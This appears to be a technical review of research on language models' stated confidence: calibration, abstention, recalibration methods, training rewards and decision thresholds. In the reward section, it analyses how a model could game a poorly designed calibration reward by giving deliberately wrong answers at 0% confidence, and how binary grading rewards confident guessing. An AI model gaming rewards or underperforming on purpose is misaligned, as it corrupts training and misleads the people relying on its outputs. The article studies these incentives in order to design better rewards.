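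Stated confidence improved the predictions for all four models even after the researchers accounted for token-based confidence and these other factors. For GPT-4o, it raised pseudo-R², a measure of fit, from 0.153 to 0.215. The two kinds of confidence were only moderately correlated (0.32 to 0.43). These results are evidence that stated confidence reflects something about the model beyond the question's difficulty, although the difficulty scores for all four models came from GPT-4o.

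The researchers also changed Gemma's activations directly. They calculated the average difference in activations between questions where the model strongly favored its best answer over abstaining and questions where the two options were closer. They then added or subtracted this difference while the model answered 500 other questions. Its abstention rate ranged from 66.5% with the strongest push toward low confidence to 7.0% with the strongest push toward high confidence.

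A statistical analysis attributed 67% of the effect to shifts in confidence and 26% to a change in how Gemma turned confidence into decisions. This breakdown is less informative than it appears, because the measure of confidence nearly determines whether the model abstains. The measure was the probability of the best answer minus the probability of abstaining, and Gemma always gave its most probable option. The intervention shows that these activations control abstention, but it can't show that a separate estimate of whether the answer is right controls it.

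In a final experiment, the models were told to answer only if their confidence exceeded a threshold, which varied from 0% to 100%. They abstained more often at higher thresholds. At a token-based confidence of 80%, a model that followed the instruction exactly would switch from answering to abstaining at a threshold of 80%. DeepSeek's estimated switching point was 76%, but GPT-4o's was 46%, so GPT-4o abstained much more readily than instructed.

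### A gap that recalibration cannot close

Although stated confidence helped predict the models' decisions, it was a poor guide to whether their answers were right.

| Model | Stated confidence: ECE | ECE after correction | Stated confidence: AUROC | Token-based confidence: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.241 | 0.018 | 0.533 | 0.631 |
| GPT-4o | 0.266 | 0.001 | 0.546 | 0.746 |
| DeepSeek 671B | 0.159 | 0.032 | 0.559 | 0.681 |
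| Qwen 80B | 0.187 | 0.005 | 0.604 | 0.703 |

With 1,000 questions, the standard error of these AUROCs is roughly 0.02, so Gemma's 0.533 is barely distinguishable from guessing. Token-based confidence ranked answers better for every model.

Kumaran and colleagues corrected the ratings with isotonic regression, which replaces each rating with a success rate learned from other questions and never maps a higher rating to a lower rate. This removed nearly all the calibration error. But the gap in AUROC remained, because any correction based only on the rating gives the same number to a right answer and a wrong answer that were both rated "Highly likely".

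GPT-4o's corrected ratings are accurate on average but nearly the same for every question, much like Model A's. Their spread can be calculated from a formula linking AUROC to the spread of a calibrated confidence. GPT-4o got 63.7% of the questions right, so with an AUROC of 0.546, perfectly calibrated ratings for two random questions would differ by about 4 percentage points on average. With the token-based AUROC of 0.746, they would differ by about 23 points.

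The gap may be smaller on other questions. In a different experiment on ordinary trivia, Gemma 3 27B's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.75 for its average token probability. The models here also gave their answers and ratings without reasoning first, and Dai and Wang's tests suggest that newer models generally do better.

### When the model forms its confidence

The trivia experiment comes from *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence*, which traced how a confidence rating forms inside Gemma. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and the activations at each position can depend only on that position and earlier ones. The model might evaluate its answer only when prompted for a rating, or it might do so earlier and then retrieve the result.

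The researchers concentrated on the line break immediately after the answer. The request for a rating came later in the text, so the activations at the line break could not depend on it. Three interventions suggest that Gemma had already formed a confidence by that point:

- Copying the line-break activations from a low-confidence question into a high-confidence one lowered the rating, although the question and answer stayed the same. Copying in the other direction raised it.
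- Replacing the activations for the answer with averages reduced the rating to the lowest level. Restoring the original activations at the line break alone recovered part of the drop.
- Preventing the position where the rating begins from using the question and answer changed only about 10% of ratings, no more than a control. Preventing it from using the line break changed about 21%.

The last result came from a short prompt. With a longer prompt, blocking the line break had no more effect than the control, possibly because the information could take other routes. The general pattern also appeared in Qwen 2.5 7B and on two other question sets. Most of the tests gave similar results in a reasoning model, Magistral Small.

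The confidence stored at the line break reflected more than the token probabilities. Six measures based on these probabilities explained 10% of the variation in Gemma's ratings, while the activations at the line break explained 38%. The paper concludes that the model evaluates how well the answer fits the question. That seems plausible, but the extra variation explained by the activations could also include biases unrelated to correctness. The ratings were no better than token probabilities at identifying right answers.

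The experiment also helps clarify what it means for a model to have access to its own state. The researchers gave Gemma its earlier answer as text, which produces the same activations at the line break as generating the answer again. The model therefore doesn't need a memory of how it arrived at the answer. Its advantage over an outside observer comes from applying its own knowledge to the text, so a copy of the model reading the same text would have the same advantage.

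### Separate signals for confidence and accuracy

Even if a model's activations contain information about its accuracy, its stated confidence may not reflect it. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, trained linear probes on the activations of Qwen2.5-7B. One probe explained up to 55% of the variation in the model's accuracy across questions, and another explained up to 85% of the variation in its stated confidence.

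Each probe picks out a direction in the space of activations. The direction that predicts accuracy was nearly perpendicular to the one that predicts the stated confidence, with a cosine similarity below 0.04 (1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones). This could explain how a model can contain useful information about its accuracy and still state a poor confidence estimate.

Perpendicular directions are weaker evidence of separate signals than they may seem. This model's activations have 3,584 dimensions, so even two random directions are typically nearly perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of about 0.02 in magnitude. Signals along perpendicular directions can also be correlated if the activations tend to vary along both at once. The correlation between the two probes' predictions would show how separate the signals are in practice.

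Miao and Ungar also found that the relationship depends on the prompt. Using a different method, they calculated a confidence direction by comparing activations for high and low confidence, and an accuracy direction by comparing activations for high and low accuracy. The cosine similarity between the two directions was +0.26 when the model only rated its confidence, but −0.63 when it had to solve the problem and rate its confidence together. They suggest that reasoning about the problem contaminates the confidence signal. This may not apply to larger models, since DeepSeek Flash's confidence was more informative in Meyer and colleagues' trivia test when it gave the answer and the rating together.

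*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* found a large gap between stated confidence and internal signals in another small model, Gemma 3 4B. On 1,000 trivia questions, the model's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.554, compared with 0.701 for the spread of its token probabilities and 0.805 for a probe on its last layer. The paper attributes the poor confidence ratings to the model failing to report information it already has.

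This explanation is incomplete because the probe was trained on answers marked right or wrong. It may have learned that certain subjects produce more errors, which a classifier given only the question could also learn. The amount of available information also varies. On the hard multiple-choice questions used by Kumaran and colleagues, probes on Gemma 3 27B's activations just before it answered predicted correctness with an AUROC of at most 0.59. Even a stated confidence that accurately reflected that signal would have been a weak guide to success.

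### Dependence on wording

If stated confidence directly reported an internal estimate, changing the question's wording should have little effect on it. Ghosh and colleagues compared three formats: a 0–100 scale, verbal labels, and a choice to answer or pass. The resulting rankings barely correlated. The highest correlation, between the verbal labels and the choice to answer or pass, was only 0.25. The 0–100 scale had a slight but statistically significant negative correlation with that choice (−0.07), so higher numbers went with slightly more passing.

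The formats account for some of this. Most of the numerical ratings were near the top of the scale, leaving little variation to compare with the other formats. A yes-or-no choice also limits the correlation. If a model skips a quarter of the questions, even a perfect ranking would have a correlation of only 0.75 with its choices, though that is still well above 0.25.

Prompt wording also affected how models used their confidence. When Kumaran and colleagues gave Gemma the threshold instructions that worked for GPT-4o, it abstained less than 5% of the time until the threshold reached 80%. They then wrote 20 paraphrases with the help of another model and used the one that made Gemma abstain every time at a threshold of 100%. Gemma's responsiveness to thresholds therefore results partly from how they selected the prompt.

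Imitation easily explains these effects, because different wording calls for different kinds of reply. But the effects don't rule out an internal estimate that the model translates badly into numbers, labels or choices. The finding that models are more confident in an answer presented as their own fits both explanations, since the presentation could change either the model's evaluation of the answer or how it expresses that evaluation.

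### Estimates of general ability

Models can also be asked how capable they are overall. Variengien (2026), in *LLMs don’t know who they are*, reports quick experiments in which recent models underestimated themselves. Claude Fable 5.2 and the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 gave themselves similar scores on Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Fable 5.2 is actually one of the two models at the top of the index, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

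Without a system prompt (the developer's instructions at the start of a conversation), the models usually identified their family correctly, such as Claude or ChatGPT, but not their version or size. Variengien also let them search the web and run code to test their own abilities, but their estimates barely changed. Most of the changes came when a model determined when its training data ended and inferred that it must be a model released later.

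Variengien suggests that models' self-assessments draw more on text about earlier models than on their own behavior. That would explain why recent models underestimate themselves, since their training text mostly describes weaker systems. It would also explain why extensive training on hard tasks seems to have little effect on how they describe themselves. But the underestimates could also arise because developers train models to be modest, or because models asked to place themselves on the index tend not to give scores higher than any in their training text. Asking models to predict their results on specific tests would avoid using an unfamiliar scale.

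These underestimates contrast with the overconfidence of coding agents in their patches. If a model based its estimated chance of success on a low estimate of its general ability, it should be underconfident about individual tasks too. The two kinds of estimate probably draw on different information, so a low estimate of general ability isn't evidence that a model's confidence in a particular patch is too low.

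### Is it only generated text?

Vandeventer, Imrem and Wild (2026) argue in *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* that a stated confidence is just more text. In their view, a language model learns how people express confidence but not how often people are right when they express it. They think calibration has to be imposed from outside and that larger models won't solve the problem. All three are affiliated with the company Duo Dimensio, and their paper argues for using a different class of model for important quantitative decisions.

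Whether a stated confidence is informative depends on how the model's internal processing determines the number. A confidence can be informative even though it is text, since a model's answers are text too and many are right. A whole number from 0 to 100 can carry up to 6.7 bits of information, and only one bit is needed to indicate whether an answer is right.

The experiments on model internals are evidence against the view that stated confidence only imitates conversational style. In Gemma, changing the activations at one line break changed the confidence rating even though the text stayed the same, and those activations depended on the answer. Stated confidence also predicted when models would abstain, even after accounting for question difficulty and token probabilities. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) report in *LLMs Learn Different Forms of Metacognition* that, after training, confidence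 on unfamiliar subjects tracked how consistent a model's answers were.

The skeptics have a stronger case on calibration. The ratings in the abstention experiment were far from the actual success rates until the researchers corrected them using past outcomes. Ordinary text doesn't show how often a new model will be right, because people wrote it before the model existed. Imitation could explain how a model turns an internal signal into a number, even if it doesn't explain the signal.

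Vandeventer and colleagues also argue that a language model has no natural way to abstain. All four models in the abstention experiment abstained on between 27% and 82% of questions when given the option, but the prompt encouraged abstaining. Another model, Llama 3.1 70B, abstained on only 4%, and the researchers excluded it from the analysis.

The evidence therefore suggests that models have some information about their own answers but express it through habits learned from text. It is less clear how much of that information an observer could get from the question and the model's past results. On the hard multiple-choice questions, stated confidence reflected the model's state closely enough to predict its decisions, but it hardly predicted whether the answers were right.

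## Can training and correction make stated confidence more informative?

An intervention that improves calibration may only raise or lower a model's confidence estimates, as the bug-finding prompt did with GPT-5.2-Codex, or it may make them depend more on whether the work is right. A drop in ECE could reflect either change, so the results below include AUROC where available.

### Two ways to recalibrate

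Recalibration moves the numbers on purpose. It uses past outcomes to learn a rule that replaces each stated confidence with an estimate of the success rate at that level. One common method, Platt scaling, is named after the computer scientist John Platt and fits a smooth curve:

1. Collect past tasks with their stated confidence c and their outcomes.
2. Convert each confidence to log-odds, x = ln(c / (1 − c)).
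3. Find the constants a and b for which the corrected confidences, 1 / (1 + e^−(ax + b)), have the lowest total logarithmic penalty on the past outcomes.
4. Use the same a and b to correct the confidence on new tasks.

In the 100-task example, Model C's confidences of 0.99 and 0.80 correspond to log-odds of 4.60 and 1.39. The best fit is a ≈ 0.95 and b ≈ −2.16, which turns 0.99 into 0.9 and 0.80 into 0.3, the same confidences Model B gives. This removes all the calibration error, but the AUROC stays at 0.8125 because the same 50 tasks still have the higher confidence.

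A confidence of exactly 100% has infinite log-odds, which is a problem with models that state it often. The tester can cap these values just below 100%, or use Platt's original version, which applies a and b to the stated confidence instead of its log-odds.

Isotonic regression, which Kumaran and colleagues used to correct verbal ratings, doesn't assume a particular curve:

1. Sort the past tasks by stated confidence and calculate the success rate at each value.
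2. Wherever the success rate falls as confidence rises, merge the two neighboring groups and use their combined success rate.
3. Repeat until the success rates never fall.
4. Give each new task the success rate of the group its confidence belongs to.

Suppose a model states 80%, 90% and 95% confidence on 20 tasks each, and succeeds on 6, 14 and 12 of them. The success rates are 30%, 70% and 60%. Because the rate falls between the top two groups, the correction merges them into one group with 26 successes in 40 tasks. It then maps 80% to 30%, and both 90% and 95% to 65%. Merging creates ties, which can change AUROC slightly. Model C's success rates rise from 30% to 90%, so nothing merges and the result is the same as with Platt scaling.

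The two methods differ on the backwards model, which gives 0.3 to the easier tasks and 0.9 to the harder ones. Platt scaling can fit a negative value of a, which reverses the order and recovers Model B's numbers. Isotonic regression can't reverse the order, so it merges the groups and gives every task 0.6. Platt scaling also needs fewer past tasks because it estimates only two constants, but it fits poorly if the true relationship has a different shape.

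### What a correction cannot do

If successes and failures have identical confidence distributions, the right correction replaces every number with the base rate of success. Platt scaling would set its slope, a, to 0, and isotonic regression would merge all the groups. With few past tasks, either method may instead fit chance differences and produce corrected numbers that vary without being informative about success. Testers should therefore fit the correction on some tasks and score it on others.

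A correction also depends on the tasks used to fit it. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested this with 12 versions of four small open models. It used P(True), the probability a model assigns to its answer being correct, instead of a stated confidence, but the same problem applies to both. After an isotonic correction, only answers with a corrected probability above 75% were released. When the correction was fitted on questions from TriviaQA and used on PopQA, which includes many obscure subjects, fewer than 75% of the released answers were right. A correction fitted on PopQA was too cautious on TriviaQA.

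If the base rate of success has changed but the distributions of stated confidence among successes and among failures have not, the tester need only multiply the corrected odds by the new base-rate odds and divide by the old ones.

How well a correction works also depends on how many past outcomes it is fitted on. For OLMo 3 7B, one of Moon's models, a correction fitted on 100 labeled answers did worse at the 75% threshold than abstaining on every question. With 200 labels it did better than abstaining, and with 2,540 it improved only a little more.

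### Grading that rewards a guess

Since no correction can separate tasks that received the same number, the model itself has to produce more informative numbers. Ordinary training gives it little reason to. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that models state falsehoods confidently partly because tests reward guessing. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If an answer has probability p of being right, then

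expected score for answering = p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

expected score for "I don't know" = 0.

When a wrong answer scores the same as an abstention, guessing raises a model's expected score whenever the guess has any chance of being right. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined grade this way, and the tenth gives at most partial credit for admitting uncertainty. Developers select models by these scores, so a model that abstains when unsure is at a disadvantage.

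A penalty for wrong answers changes the incentive. If a wrong answer costs t / (1 − t) points, answering has an expected score of

p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t),

which is positive only when p is greater than t. A penalty of 1 corresponds to a threshold of 50%, and a penalty of 3 to a threshold of 75%. The 100-task example shows how much this matters. One model answers everything and gets 60 right. Another knows which half is harder and answers only the easier half, getting 45 right and 5 wrong.

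| Penalty for a wrong answer | Answers everything | Answers only the easier half |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 45 |
| 1 | 20 | 40 |
| 3 | −60 | 30 |
| 9 | −300 | 0 |

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) compare OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-5-mini on the factual test SimpleQA. o4-mini scores slightly higher on accuracy, but it answers nearly every question and gets more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini makes far fewer errors because it often abstains.

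One proposal is to state the scoring rule in the question so that a model can adjust to it. Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 all abstained more when the threshold was higher, but with penalties of 3 and 9 for wrong answers, they still scored below a model that always abstains. The smaller models Moon tested hardly responded to the threshold. Adding the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" raised their average abstention rate from 20% to 91% at a threshold of 75%. With that line, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the rate by less than one percentage point.

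Developers can also reward abstention during training. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a moderate reward for "I don't know" significantly reduced wrong answers without severely hurting performance, especially in larger models.

The argument about grading explains guessing better than it explains inflated confidence. Right-or-wrong grading ignores stated confidence, so a model can guess, state 10% confidence, and still get the point if the guess is correct. This grading therefore doesn't reward high confidence or any other particular level.

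Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) show in *Beyond Binary Rewards* how uninformative a model's stated confidence can become. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many replies and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. When they rewarded Qwen2.5-7B only for right answers on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs, its accuracy rose from 39.7% to 63.0%. Its ECE was then 0.37, equal to its share of wrong answers, and its AUROC was 0.50, so it must have stated close to 100% confidence nearly every time.

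The model's expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.53 before training. Training lowered it, but only because more answers were right. On six other question sets, accuracy hardly changed and ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46. Some of this may reflect how Damani and colleagues asked for confidence, since they had the trained model complete a sentence added after its answer.

Other kinds of training can make a model overconfident without making its confidence much less informative. Moon compared four models before and after preference optimization, which trains a model toward replies that people or other models prefer. On multiple-choice questions, the average probability of the chosen option rose by about nine points relative to accuracy. After a temperature correction, the calibration error and AUROC were nearly the same as before preference optimization. Moon measured token probabilities, so stated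 confidence may behave differently.

### A reward for calibrated confidence

Damani and colleagues also trained the model with a reward that depends on its stated confidence. If y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c is the stated confidence, then

reward = y − (c − y)².

The reward is 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier penalty, which is the squared difference between that value and the stated confidence. At 90% confidence, a right answer scores 0.99 and a wrong one scores −0.81. A wrong answer at 10% confidence scores −0.01.

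One might worry that the model would give up accuracy for an easier calibration score, but the expected reward shows why it shouldn't. Suppose an answer has probability p of being right. The expected Brier penalty is p(1 − p) + (c − p)², so

expected reward = p − p(1 − p) − (c − p)² = p² − (c − p)².

If an answer has probability p of being right, the best confidence to state is c = p, which gives an expected reward of p². This increases with p, so the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its true probability.

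The reward for a correct answer must be large enough relative to the Brier penalty. With the penalty alone, a model could earn the maximum reward by giving a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence. If a correct answer earned only half a point, an honest attempt with probability p of success would have a best expected reward of p² − p/2. That is negative for any p between 0 and 0.5, so on hard questions the model would do better by giving a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence, which earns 0.

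The logarithmic score causes the same problem even when a correct answer earns a full point. An honest answer then scores lower on average than a deliberate error unless it has more than about a 65% chance of being right. Damani and colleagues prove that no finite reward for being right fully solves this, because the logarithmic penalty is unbounded.

They trained the model on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. They removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two thirds of these so that the model would see some questions it couldn't reliably answer. In each reply, the model reasoned, answered, analyzed its uncertainty and stated a confidence. The table compares this method with training with the correctness reward, and with a separate classifier that learned to predict whether the correctness-trained model was right. The last three columns are averages over the six other question sets.

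| Training | HotpotQA: accuracy | AUROC | ECE | Other sets: accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Correctness reward and classifier | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| Calibration reward | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

On HotpotQA, the calibration reward nearly eliminated calibration error with almost no loss of accuracy. The Brier score was 0.21, compared with 0.37 for the correctness reward. Most of that improvement came from adjusting the overall level of stated confidence, since stating 62% for every answer would have scored about 0.235. Only the remaining improvement of about 0.025 required telling right answers from wrong ones.

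The gain in AUROC on the other question sets, from 0.50 to 0.68, is more impressive because a simple correction could not have produced it. The ECE on those sets is still high, at 0.21. When the trained model gave several contradictory answers to one of these questions, its confidences in them often added up to more than 100%.

The uncertainty analysis contributed less than the reward did. Without the analysis, the trained model's ECE on HotpotQA was only 0.09. Adding the analysis to the correctness-trained model reduced its ECE from 0.37 to 0.34.

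The results were weaker for mathematics. A model trained with the calibration reward on 15,000 problems had an AUROC of 0.67, while the separate classifier reached 0.78. Training the model on 500 written uncertainty analyses before using the calibration reward also raised its AUROC to 0.78, but its accuracy on other subjects fell from 50.9% to 44%.

### Numbers the model never tries

Reinforcement learning can reward only the replies a model produces. Wang and colleagues found that this limits calibration rewards, because models initially state only a few high numbers. They sampled ten replies per mathematics question from Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B. Fewer than 5% of the replies had a confidence below 50%, and wrong answers also received high confidence.

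If the model states a particular confidence with probability π, each training step changes its tendency to state that value in proportion to

π × (expected reward for that value − average expected reward).

Suppose a model has a 30% chance of answering a question correctly, and it states 95% confidence on 99% of its attempts and 30% on the rest. Stating 30% would receive a much higher reward, but because the model rarely does so, training pushes it toward that answer about 25 times more weakly than if it stated the two values equally often.

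When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with the calibration reward, ECE fell but AUROC did not rise. The model kept using a few dominant confidence values. Its accuracy dropped by 39.1% between an easier and a harder mathematics test, but its average confidence dropped by only 9.7%, another case of the hard–easy effect.

The proposed remedy, CalibSFT, broadens the range of stated confidence levels before reinforcement learning begins. The model attempts each question 50 times, and each attempt gets a target confidence halfway between the success rate on that question and the attempt's outcome (100% if right, 0% if wrong). If 60% of attempts succeed, a right answer gets a target of 80% and a wrong one gets 30%. The targets still average 60%, but the model also learns to distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones.

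The model then learns from equal numbers of examples at each target value. Without this balancing, 61% of the targets would have been exactly 0% or 100%. The model learns confidence from all the examples but reasoning only from the correct ones, so that it doesn't imitate its own mistakes.

The table gives averages over eight mathematics tests and eight tests of general reasoning and knowledge. All the training used mathematics.

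| Training of Qwen3-8B | Mathematics: AUROC | ECE | General: AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.719 | 0.344 | 0.657 | 0.469 |
| CalibSFT | 0.799 | 0.142 | 0.612 | 0.255 |
| Calibration reward | 0.824 | 0.145 | 0.694 | 0.312 |
| CalibSFT, then calibration reward | 0.863 | 0.086 | 0.713 | 0.182 |

The combination was best on every measure, and CalibSFT also improved the average AUROC and ECE of four other reinforcement learning methods. On the general tests, CalibSFT alone nearly halved the ECE but lowered the AUROC, so stated confidence was better calibrated but less informative about which answers were correct.

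A narrow range of starting values seems to slow learning rather than prevent it, which makes it a less severe problem than the training curves suggest. The calibration reward alone raised AUROC on mathematics from 0.719 to 0.824.

Training on confidence targets can also fail by teaching a model to state nearly the same confidence for every answer. Moon trained OLMo 3 7B to state the corrected P(True) values. In two of three training runs, the model ended up stating 29% for about 99% of its answers, which was close to its actual success rate. Its Brier score improved a great deal, but its stated confidence gave little information about which answers were correct. The same procedure worked better on Qwen2.5-7B, which learned to use 14 different values.

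### Accuracy near the training data, consistency elsewhere

The gains in AUROC were usually smaller outside the subjects used in training. Yax and colleagues studied why by training ten small open models to predict their accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering. They defined accuracy as the probability that the model assigns to the right option. The questions covered general science, medicine and arithmetic, and the test questions came from topics left out of training.

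Before training, the models' stated confidence had almost no correlation with accuracy (0.04). After training, confidence read by a probe on the models' activations had a correlation of 0.73. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the effect of training because the second figure doesn't measure the confidence stated in the models' replies.

They then compared the trained confidence with the consistency of the model's answers. Consistency is 0 if the model spreads its probability evenly over the options and 1 if it puts all of it on one option. On medical questions from new topics, the trained confidence of Qwen3.5-9B correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). On arithmetic, it correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84).

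Similarity to the training questions seems to explain the difference. The arithmetic test questions resembled those used in training, while medical topics such as ophthalmology were new. When models trained on arithmetic predicted their accuracy on science or medicine, their confidence also tracked consistency. Across more than 38,000 test questions, confidence was closer to consistency on questions less similar to the training questions.

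A consistency signal can't detect errors that a model makes every time. Suppose a model puts 97% of its probability on one of four options and 1% on each of the others. Its accuracy is 97% if its top option is right and 1% if it is wrong, but its consistency is about 0.88 either way. Any confidence score based only on consistency must therefore be the same in both cases.

Yax and colleagues found this pattern. On unfamiliar topics, trained confidence was far too high for many questions where accuracy was close to zero. It also never fell below 25%, the accuracy of a random guess among four options. A model is least consistent when it spreads its answers evenly over the four options, and its accuracy is then exactly 25%, so a signal based on consistency cannot indicate lower accuracy.

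Consistency is still useful on new subjects because a competent model is usually right when it strongly favors one answer. But a model can learn a common misconception from its training text as firmly as a fact. Yax and colleagues suggest that a model may be unable to detect such errors on its own. To catch them, it needs outside information, such as marked answers to similar questions.

Accuracy tracking has been compared to an outside observer who learns where a model is strong from a record of its results. If the comparison holds, a different model should be able to learn the same thing. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) tested models from five families, with 3 billion to 72 billion parameters, and found that a model was not consistently better than another model at predicting its own correctness.

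### Training on repeated answers

In small models, asking the same question many times gives a more informative signal than the model's stated confidence, but takes more computation. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* tried to train Gemma 3 4B to state a confidence that reflects this signal in a single reply. The model answered each of 2,000 trivia questions ten times, and the number of right answers set the target confidence for that question, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten.

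The targets are based on how many answers are correct, not how many match, although the paper calls this self-consistency. A wrong answer repeated ten times gets a target of 5% despite perfect agreement. The method therefore needs an answer key, and it gives the model examples of consistent errors, which sampling agreement alone does not.

The preregistered plan kept only questions where the model's most common answer was right, to avoid training on wrong answers. The plan failed, with AUROC on 1,000 new trivia questions falling from 0.554 to 0.509 and accuracy from 57.2% to 49.6%. The filter had removed 893 questions, including nearly all those with low confidence targets. Since almost every remaining target was high, the model could do well in training by always stating 95%.

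A second attempt, which was not part of the registered plan, used all 2,000 questions and raised AUROC to 0.774. Training with targets randomly shuffled among the questions gave an AUROC of 0.501, so the improvement depended on the targets and not just on practice with the format. The retrained model's stated confidence also ranked answers better than the original model's token probabilities, but not as well as the best probe on the original activations (0.837).

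Accuracy fell by 7.5 points in the second attempt, almost the same as in the first. The first attempt had used only right answers, so training on wrong ones probably wasn't the main cause of the drop.

The gain was smaller on MMLU, which covers different subjects, with AUROC rising from 0.535 to 0.616. Accuracy rose from 54% to 77%, which is hard to believe after training on 2,000 trivia questions. The trained model wrote its answers in a new format that required a different program to read, so the MMLU results should be replicated before anyone relies on them.

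The retrained model stated a confidence of either 5% or 95% on nearly every trivia question. It was right on 77.1% of the answers it rated 95% and 22.3% of those it rated 5%. Its Brier score was about 0.21, compared with 0.25 for always stating 50%. Replacing the two confidence values with 77% and 22% would improve the score to about 0.175 without changing how the answers rank by confidence.

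## When is a stated confidence good enough to act on?

A stated confidence is useful for a decision if acting on it gives better results, on average, than acting on the base rate alone. This depends on both the model and what the reader stands to gain or lose.

Suppose the engineer must either merge a patch or write the fix herself, which takes two hours. Merging a working patch saves her those two hours. Merging a broken one costs her four hours more than writing the fix would have. If a patch has probability p of working, merging it instead of rejecting it saves on average

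p × benefit − (1 − p) × cost.

This is positive when

p > cost / (cost + benefit).

Her threshold is therefore 4 / (4 + 2), or two thirds. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces this kind of rule to C. K. Chow, who in 1970 worked out when a classifier should abstain.

### What the three models are worth

In the 100-task example, if each accepted success gains 1 and each accepted failure loses 2, the threshold is again two thirds. The base rate of 0.6 is below it, so someone who knows only the base rate should accept nothing.

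| Decision | Successes accepted | Failures accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 60 | 40 | −20 |
| Accept nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Follow Model A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Follow Model B | 45 | 5 | 35 |
| Follow Model C at face value | 60 | 40 | −20 |
| Follow Model C after recalibration | 45 | 5 | 35 |

Model A's confidence is harmless but adds no information beyond the base rate. Model B's confidence is worth 35, compared with 60 for a perfect report. Taking Model C's numbers at face value does harm because 0.80 is above the threshold.

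The results change with the stakes. If each failure means a loss of 5, the threshold is 0.83, and Model C's unadjusted numbers lead to the same choices as Model B's, for a total of 20. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025) makes the general point that a score needs to be accurate only around the threshold, because errors that leave a case on the correct side don't affect the decision. If a failure loses only a quarter of what a success gains, the threshold is 0.2 and even Model B's report adds nothing, because the reader should accept both groups anyway.

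Medical researchers run the same comparison on diagnostic scores. *Integrating Clinical Priorities into the Technical Validation of Machine Learning Classifiers* counts a classifier as adding value only if using it is better than both treating every patient and treating none.

The report can be much less valuable when the work is easy to check. Suppose the engineer can find out whether any result is right, and each check subtracts 0.25 from her total. Checking all 100 tasks and accepting the successes gives 60 − 25 = 35, without using any stated confidence. With Model B's stated confidences, she can accept the easier half unchecked and check only the harder half, which gives 37.5. The report therefore adds only 2.5 to the best she can do without it.

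### Averaging over thresholds

A developer who publishes a model doesn't know what thresholds its users will have. Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *BAS*, therefore average the result over all thresholds between 0 and 1. At threshold t, an accepted right answer earns 1 point and an accepted wrong one loses t / (1 − t). Averaged over thresholds, an answer with stated confidence s contributes

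s if it is right, and s + ln(1 − s) if it is wrong.

Model B scores 0.36, Model A 0.23 and Model C 0.10. A reader whose threshold is unknown would therefore do better using the base rate than Model C's uncorrected numbers.

Wu and colleagues tested 12 models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. All of them scored below zero on SimpleQA's factual questions, where never answering would have scored zero. All of them scored above zero on MedQA's medical questions, and Wu and colleagues conclude that the larger models' confidence supports reliable decisions there.

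That conclusion is too generous, because a constant confidence can also score above zero. GPT-4o answered 91.3% of the medical questions correctly, and stating 91.3% every time would have scored 0.70, the same as its actual confidences. DeepSeek-R1's confidences scored slightly higher than stating its overall accuracy every time would have (0.76 against 0.72).

On SimpleQA, isotonic recalibration raised Llama 3.3's score from −2.97 to 0.024, while a constant confidence of 19.4%, the model's accuracy, would have scored about 0.020. Recalibration therefore made the stated confidence much less harmful to act on, but barely more informative than the base rate.

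### Who should apply the rule?

A user could tell the model the stakes and let it decide whether to answer. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested this with penalties for wrong answers that ranged from 0.1 to 100 points. The models hardly changed how often they abstained, even when the prompt told them to use their confidence to decide.

The researchers then applied the threshold rule themselves, using each model's stated confidence. On the expert questions in Humanity's Last Exam, with penalties of 10 or more, this raised GPT-5-mini's average score from −0.54 to −0.09 (on a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty). All ten models improved, but none reached 0, the score for never answering. A penalty of 10 requires 91% confidence to answer, and the models stated confidence that high for too many wrong answers.

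Kumaran and colleagues got models to abstain more by raising an explicit confidence threshold, so the format of the instruction probably matters. But if users know the stakes and have a record of outcomes, it seems safer to use that record to correct the stated confidence and then apply the decision rule outside the model.

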